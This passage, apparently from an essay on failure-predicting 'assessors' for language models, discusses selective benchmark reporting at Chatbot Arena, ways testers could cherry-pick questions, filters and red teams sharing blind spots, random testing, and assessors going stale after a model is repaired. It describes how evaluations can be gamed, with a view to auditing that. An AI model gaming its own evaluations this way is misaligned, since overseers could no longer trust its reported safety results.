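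*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence for language models from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. The site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4. To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The scores' margins of error overlapped, but a company that can publish only the higher one benefits from luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a competitor of the companies they criticise.

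But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for benchmarks or report scores strategically. It compared two sets of estimates of models' abilities, one from benchmarks whose results major developers had published and one from other benchmarks. This comparison could easily miss someone selecting questions within a benchmark.

Fixing the questions before the test normally prevents this kind of selection, because nobody has seen the results yet. But with an assessor, a tester can pick questions the model is likely to get right and truthfully say they chose them before running it. The questions therefore have to be chosen at random, preferably by someone with no interest in the score.

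An assessor can also help detect this selection. In the hazardous-task example, 100 random tasks would average about 30% predicted success, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. The selected tasks average 18%, which is six standard errors lower and almost impossible by chance. To make this check, an auditor would need an independent assessor and access to all 1,000 tasks.

Deliberate selection can be honest. *ChartAct* (2026) selects 300 chart questions so that several trial models score about the same on them as on the full benchmark. It also tries to preserve the gaps between models, the overall difficulty and the mix of chart types. An auditor could use the same comparisons to test whether someone else's selection is representative, although a new model may have weaknesses that the trial models lack.

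Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting how many versions a company can test at once. For hazardous tasks, publishing the questions could be dangerous. Testers could partly solve this by borrowing a method from Anthropic's list of software flaws. For each unpublished flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, which is a code calculated from the flaw's details. If anyone altered the details, the hash would no longer match. A tester could likewise publish a hash of the full set of tasks before drawing any, and auditors could later verify that the set hadn't changed. The auditors would still need secure access to the tasks, and the hash wouldn't show that the full set was fair to begin with.

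### Filters and red teams with the same blind spots

A developer might use one assessor both to block dangerous prompts and to choose prompts for red-teaming. In the screening example, the filter would block all 7,750 flagged prompts, so a red team that tests only flagged prompts would have nothing left to test. The developer could then report that the search found no failures, even though the model would still fail on 2,000 of the 92,250 prompts that pass the filter.

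The Grover result is the closest published evidence for this problem, because the articles that passed its detector were the ones it was worst at recognising. However, that detector classified finished text, whereas an assessor predicts failure from a prompt.

A separate assessor for the red team helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first one. If it flags 60% of the remaining failures, the red team can find 1,200 of the 2,000. If it learned from the same records and flags only 10%, the red team can find 200. Training it on different prompts and giving it different inputs, such as the target model's activations instead of the prompt's text, should reduce the overlap in their mistakes. The developer then has to pay for a second set of test results and maintain both assessors.

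Random testing doesn't depend on either assessor. If 300 random prompts that passed the filter produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate among such prompts is below about 1%. In this example, the true rate is 2.2%, so the tester would expect six or seven failures. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.01% would take about 30,000 runs without a failure, which may be too many if people have to check the replies.

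Users can also rely too much on an assessor. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that people may confuse a safer system with a safe one, but they judge that the benefits outweigh this risk. That depends on how much less carefully people check answers when there is a filter. For example, if users without a filter catch 80% of the model's 5,000 failures, they miss 1,000. If a filter removes 3,000 of the failures but users stop checking, they miss all of the remaining 2,000, twice as many as without the filter.

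Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest educating users and designing the system with the problem in mind. A developer could show the measured failure rate for accepted answers instead of a label such as "safe", and require checks where a mistake would be serious. Those checks take up some of the time the assessor was meant to save.

### Assessors for models that have changed

An assessor's predictions apply to the version of the model that produced its training data. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* includes the time of the outcome in its definition of validity, so a prediction that is right about today's model can be wrong about next month's. No published study appears to have tested an assessor before and after its target language model was repaired. But by the end of training, the robot agents in DreamTest had stopped failing in many of the cases where their failures had been recorded,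 and there is reason to expect the same of language models.

If a developer uses an assessor to find failures and trains the target model on them, most of the repairs will be on inputs where the assessor predicts failure. Suppose training repairs 95% of the 3,000 flagged failures in the screening example and changes nothing else.

| | Failures before repair | Failure rate before | Failures after repair | Failure rate after |
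|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged prompts | 3,000 | 39% | 150 | 1.9% |
| Other prompts | 2,000 | 2.2% | 2,000 | 2.2% |

The model now fails slightly less often on the flagged prompts than on the others. A red team that kept using the assessor would find fewer failures than one choosing prompts at random. A filter that kept using it would refuse 7,750 prompts, 7,600 of which the model would now handle correctly.

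Rerunning 100 flagged prompts would reveal this change, because the tester would see about two failures instead of 39. New failures among the other prompts are harder to detect. Suppose the update also makes 1% of the correct answers in this group wrong, which raises the failure rate from 2.2% to about 3.1%. With separate random samples, the tester would need about 4,200 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Running the same prompts on both versions could reduce this to about 800, if the answers don't vary from run to run and the update fixes none of the old failures in this group.

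The developer should also keep some confirmed failures out of the training data. If the repaired model still fails on those, it may have learned only the examples it was trained on. Holding failures back delays their repair, so it is a poor choice for the most dangerous ones.

Updating the assessor requires new results from the repaired model, on random prompts as well as flagged ones. As the model improves, it takes more runs to find the same number of failures. At the new failure rate of 2.15%, it takes about 11,600 random runs to find as many failures as 5,000 runs did before the repair. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that an assessor that shares information across many language models needs fewer results from each, but someone still has to check that it works for the repaired model.

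People outside the developer may not know that a model has changed. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting systems collect only a model's name, while developers also need to know the version and whether the person used it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. An assessor should be labelled with the same information, because two products with the same model name may fail on different prompts. Users can regularly rerun a small fixed set of prompts and stop relying on the assessor if the results change. Where the developer allows it, they can also stay with one version of the model, but they keep its known failures and miss later fixes.
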